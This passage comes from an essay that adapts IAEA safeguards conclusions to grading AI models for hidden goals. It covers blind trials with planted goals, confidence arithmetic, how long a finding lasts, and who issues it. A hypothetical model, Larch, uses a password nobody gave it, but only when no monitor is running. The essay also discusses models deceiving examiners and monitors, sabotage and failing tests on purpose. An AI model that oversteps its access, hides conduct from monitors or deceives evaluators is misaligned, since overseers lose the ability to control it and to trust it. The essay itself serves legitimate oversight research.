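| Indication found | "We found an indication of a hidden goal for which we have no adequate innocent explanation: [description]." | All use stops; the developer keeps the weights for study; examiners reopen findings on related models |

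The grade "evaluation continuing" should not imply an accusation, just as the IAEA's equivalent does not. The grade "no finding" follows the agency's treatment of states with outdated small quantities protocols, and prevents a developer from presenting a lack of evidence as a good result.

The top grade is worded like the IAEA's conclusion, except that it leaves out the final inference. The IAEA concludes from "no indication" that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The examiners of a model would report only "no indication" of a hidden goal, because current detection rates are much too low to conclude that the model has none.

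Barrett and colleagues show how quickly confidence falls when an argument depends on several components. They took a small piece of a safety case, which argued that a model could not add to the risk of cyberattacks and had seven components that all had to hold. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3 per cent confidence in every component, whether they multiplied the confidences or added up the doubts.

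The top grade for hidden goals would depend on at least seven conditions too. The examiners must have had the right weights and complete records. The model must not have been trained on their tests, and it must not have recognised the tests that mattered. The planted goals must have resembled real ones, and the examiners must have explained the anomalies correctly and reported everything they found. If the examiners were 90 per cent sure of each condition, and the seven were independent, they would be only about 48 per cent sure that all seven held.

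A model may be harmless even when the case for it is faulty, so this does not mean a 52 per cent chance of a hidden goal, but it does make a precise-looking probability in the finding hard to defend. The wording therefore gives the results of the blind trials, which other people can repeat, and leaves readers to judge how far those results apply. Barrett and colleagues also suggest that confidence might improve when several different arguments support the same claim, which is a reason to combine tests of behaviour with searches of the data and the weights.

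One proposal is to make the individual estimates easier to reproduce by having language models act as a panel of experts. To assess an AI system for hidden goals, the panel would have to use models from a different developer, because models from the same developer might have the same hidden goals.

#### What the finding covers, and for how long

A finding could apply to one set of weights, to a family of related models, or to a training method. A finding about one set of weights is the easiest to defend, because examiners have tested that exact file and can identify it by its fingerprint. A finding about a family would save work when a developer sells many slightly altered versions, but an altered version could have a hidden goal that the tested one lacks, since a small amount of fine-tuning was enough to plant the goals in most auditing games.

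A finding about a training method would be the most useful, since it would cover models that do not yet exist, but it would also need far more evidence. Suppose examiners checked ten models trained in the same way, using a test that never missed a hidden goal, and found none. They could be 95 per cent confident only that the training method produced hidden goals less than about 26 per cent of the time. The finding should therefore cover one set of weights and the tools and permissions the examiners tested, since a model that has only answered questions may behave differently once it can send money.

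Safety-case research has not settled how long such a statement should last. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists when and how developers should update a safety case after deployment among its open questions. The statement would need an expiry date even if the model's weights do not change, because methods of examination improve and users find situations that no examiner had imagined. Six months would be a reasonable starting point, after which the examiners would apply their newest methods to the same weights.

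Any retraining would void the finding for the new version at once. Other events would suspend it until the examiners had looked into them:

- the examiners lose access to the logs, the weights or the staff, for whatever reason;
- the model does something in ordinary use that the evaluation did not lead them to expect;
- the developer's account of the training turns out to be wrong, as Anthropic's was on one point that METR had questioned;
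- a related model receives the grade "indication found";
- new blind trials show that the methods find fewer planted goals than before.

Whoever suspends a grade should tell the developer how to end the suspension, as the IAEA told Iran in June 2025 what the agency would need before it could give any assurance. Any permission that comes with a grade should also end when the grade does. The sanctions relief that Resolution 2231 tied to the broader conclusion was not set to end if the IAEA later withdrew that conclusion.

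#### Who issues it

The IAEA's Board takes note of the Director General's conclusions before it authorises publishing a summary. Agency staff may not seek or receive instructions from anyone outside the agency. A finding about an AI model could be produced in a similar way. Examiners would write the evaluation, a separate team would try to find flaws in it, and the head of the inspectorate would sign the finding. The developer could correct facts and ask for secrets to be removed, but could not veto or change the grade.

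An international body with exclusive rights to frontier AI would have a conflict of interest if it both trained the models and graded them, as a state would if it wrote its own IAEA conclusion. The IAEA avoids this problem because it does not run the reactors it inspects. The body's examiners would need their own budget and director, and a way to report to member states without going through the people responsible for training.

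The examiners should also publish what they could not examine. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a research group in Washington, criticised the IAEA's June 2026 report on Iran for saying less about the location of the enriched uranium than Rafael Grossi had told journalists, and for leaving out other sites where it might be buried. Iran understandably objects to a public list of such places. Publishing a list of untested situations would also carry a risk, though a milder one, because the list might end up in a later model's training data and show that model where nobody had looked. Examiners could publish the kinds of situation they left untested and give the details only to the inspectorate.

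### One model through the procedure

Suppose the international body finishes training a model called Larch in March. A separate team makes 60 copies. It plants goals in 40 of them, using several training methods, and gives the other 20 harmless extra training so that examiners can't tell which copies have planted goals just from signs of retraining. The examiners find 24 of the 40 planted goals and wrongly flag one of the other 20 copies, which gives a detection rate of 60 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. With so few copies, the true detection rate could be from about 45 to 75 per cent, and the true false-alarm rate from almost zero to about 25 per cent.

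The examiners then turn to Larch itself. By April they have found no indication of a hidden goal, but in one transcript Larch deletes a log of its own actions during a programming task. They grade Larch "evaluation continuing" and repeat the task with changes. They find that Larch deletes any large, old file when the disk is nearly full, whether or not the file records Larch's actions and whether or not a monitor is running. This is a good innocent explanation for the deletion, so in May they issue the grade "no indication".

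A reader who gave Larch a 10 per cent chance of having a hidden goal before the examination should now put it at about 4.5 per cent. If the examiners are only a quarter as likely to find an accidental goal as a planted one, which is roughly the gap reported in *The Model Organism Lottery*, the estimate should be about 9 per cent. That is barely lower than the original 10 per cent, even though the grade is the best available.

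In June, engineers train Larch further to improve its answers to medical questions. This changes its fingerprint, so the finding doesn't apply to the new version they want to release, even though nobody meant to alter its goals. The May version keeps its finding and stays in use. The examiners can compare the two versions, which should help them spot a goal that the medical training introduced. A goal already present in May would be in both versions, so they also repeat part of the original evaluation with new tests. In July they give the new version "no indication" as well.

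In August, a copy of the new version logs in to a server with a password that nobody gave it. The examiners suspend both findings the same day, because the two versions share most of their training. They then recreate the situation many times. Larch still takes the password when it has a legitimate way to log in, and even when it has no task left to complete, but only if no monitor is running. The examiners can't think of an innocent explanation. They change the grade to "indication found", and the body stops using both versions. The examiners also reopen the findings on every model that Larch helped to train.

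They then run the same situation on the May version, which also takes the password. The May finding was wrong, which will sometimes happen with a method that misses 40 per cent of planted goals. But the examiners can now test earlier versions saved during training until they find one that leaves the password alone, and look at what the model learned in between. The inspectors who investigated South Korea's 1982 plutonium experiment could not go back and rerun it.

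### Where the transfer fails

The most basic difficulty is that hidden goals have no agreed equivalent of nuclear material. Every route to a nuclear weapon requires at least one of a few materials, and the IAEA has a figure for how many kilograms matter. Nobody has agreed how lasting or strong a model's tendency must be to count as a goal. The IAEA can also leave motives out of its acquisition path analysis, while an examiner checking for a hidden goal must look for an intention or something that works like one.

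The best reply is to define the finding by conduct. Examiners could list acts that a model must not prepare or carry out in secret, such as sabotaging safety research, tampering with a successor's training data, switching off monitoring or failing a test on purpose. They could also list the ways training might produce such conduct, for example by rewarding undetected cheating. These lists would partly serve the purpose of acquisition paths, and the teams that plant goals could use them to choose which goals to plant. But nothing guarantees that the lists are complete as firmly as physics guarantees that a bomb needs fissile material.

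AI models also change much faster than countries' nuclear programs. Japan waited four and a half years for its first broader conclusion and still has most of the same plants. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September. A thorough evaluation might end after the developer had released a newer model, and a developer racing its competitors would press for a quicker evaluation.

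Access to the weights is a strong answer to this. Examiners can test a hundred copies of a model at once and rerun last month's tests on this month's version overnight. They can also plant a hidden goal in a copy and see whether their analysts find it. Nuclear inspectors have no equivalent test, because they can't copy a country and hide a reprocessing plant in it. Explaining anomalies is slower, because someone has to read the full transcripts, not just summaries, and think of alternative explanations. The pace would therefore have to depend partly on the examiners. A single international developer could arrange that more easily than rival companies could.

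If the IAEA is wrong about one country, its conclusions about others may still be right, but examiners who are wrong about an AI model are wrong about every copy of it. If a thousand separately trained models each have an independent 1 per cent chance of a hidden goal, the expected number with one is ten. There will almost certainly be a few bad models among them, which the others might help to contain. The expected number is also ten for a thousand copies of one such model, but there is a 99 per cent chance that none has a hidden goal and a 1 per cent chance that all of them do.

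The same fact makes a hidden goal easier to discover in use. Suppose each copy has a one in a thousand chance per day of doing something that reveals the goal. If these chances are independent, a thousand copies will produce at least one such slip on about 63 per cent of days, and one slip is enough to suspend the finding for all of them. This helps a good deal against a careless model, but not against one that waits for a particular opportunity, because all the copies would wait for the same one.

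The hardest objection is about how much error is tolerable. A false broader conclusion is serious, but a state with a hidden plant usually needs months or years to build a weapon, and other governments are watching too. A capable model with access to important systems might do irreversible damage in a day. People who think so may want the chance of a hidden goal to be below one in a thousand before they release a model. Setting that limit is a political choice, as it was for nuclear test inspections, but its consequences can be calculated.

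Examiners would need a detection rate of about 99.1 per cent for a single clean examination to lower the probability of a hidden goal from 10 per cent to one in a thousand. To show that rate with 95 per cent confidence, they would have to find all of about 330 planted goals. Trials of that size are feasible for AI systems, though a nuclear inspectorate could never hold them. But the best tool in AuditBench succeeded only 58 per cent of the time, and even a perfect score would apply only to the kinds of goal that testers had thought to plant.

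A developer can also reduce the danger by other means, such as monitoring. If a finding leaves a 5 per cent chance of a hidden goal, and monitoring would stop nine out of ten attempts to act on one, the chance of a successful attempt is at most about 0.5 per cent. But a model that had deceived its examiners would probably be better than average at deceiving a monitor. If monitoring stopped only half of its attempts, the figure would be 2.5 per cent, or 25 times the limit of one in a thousand.
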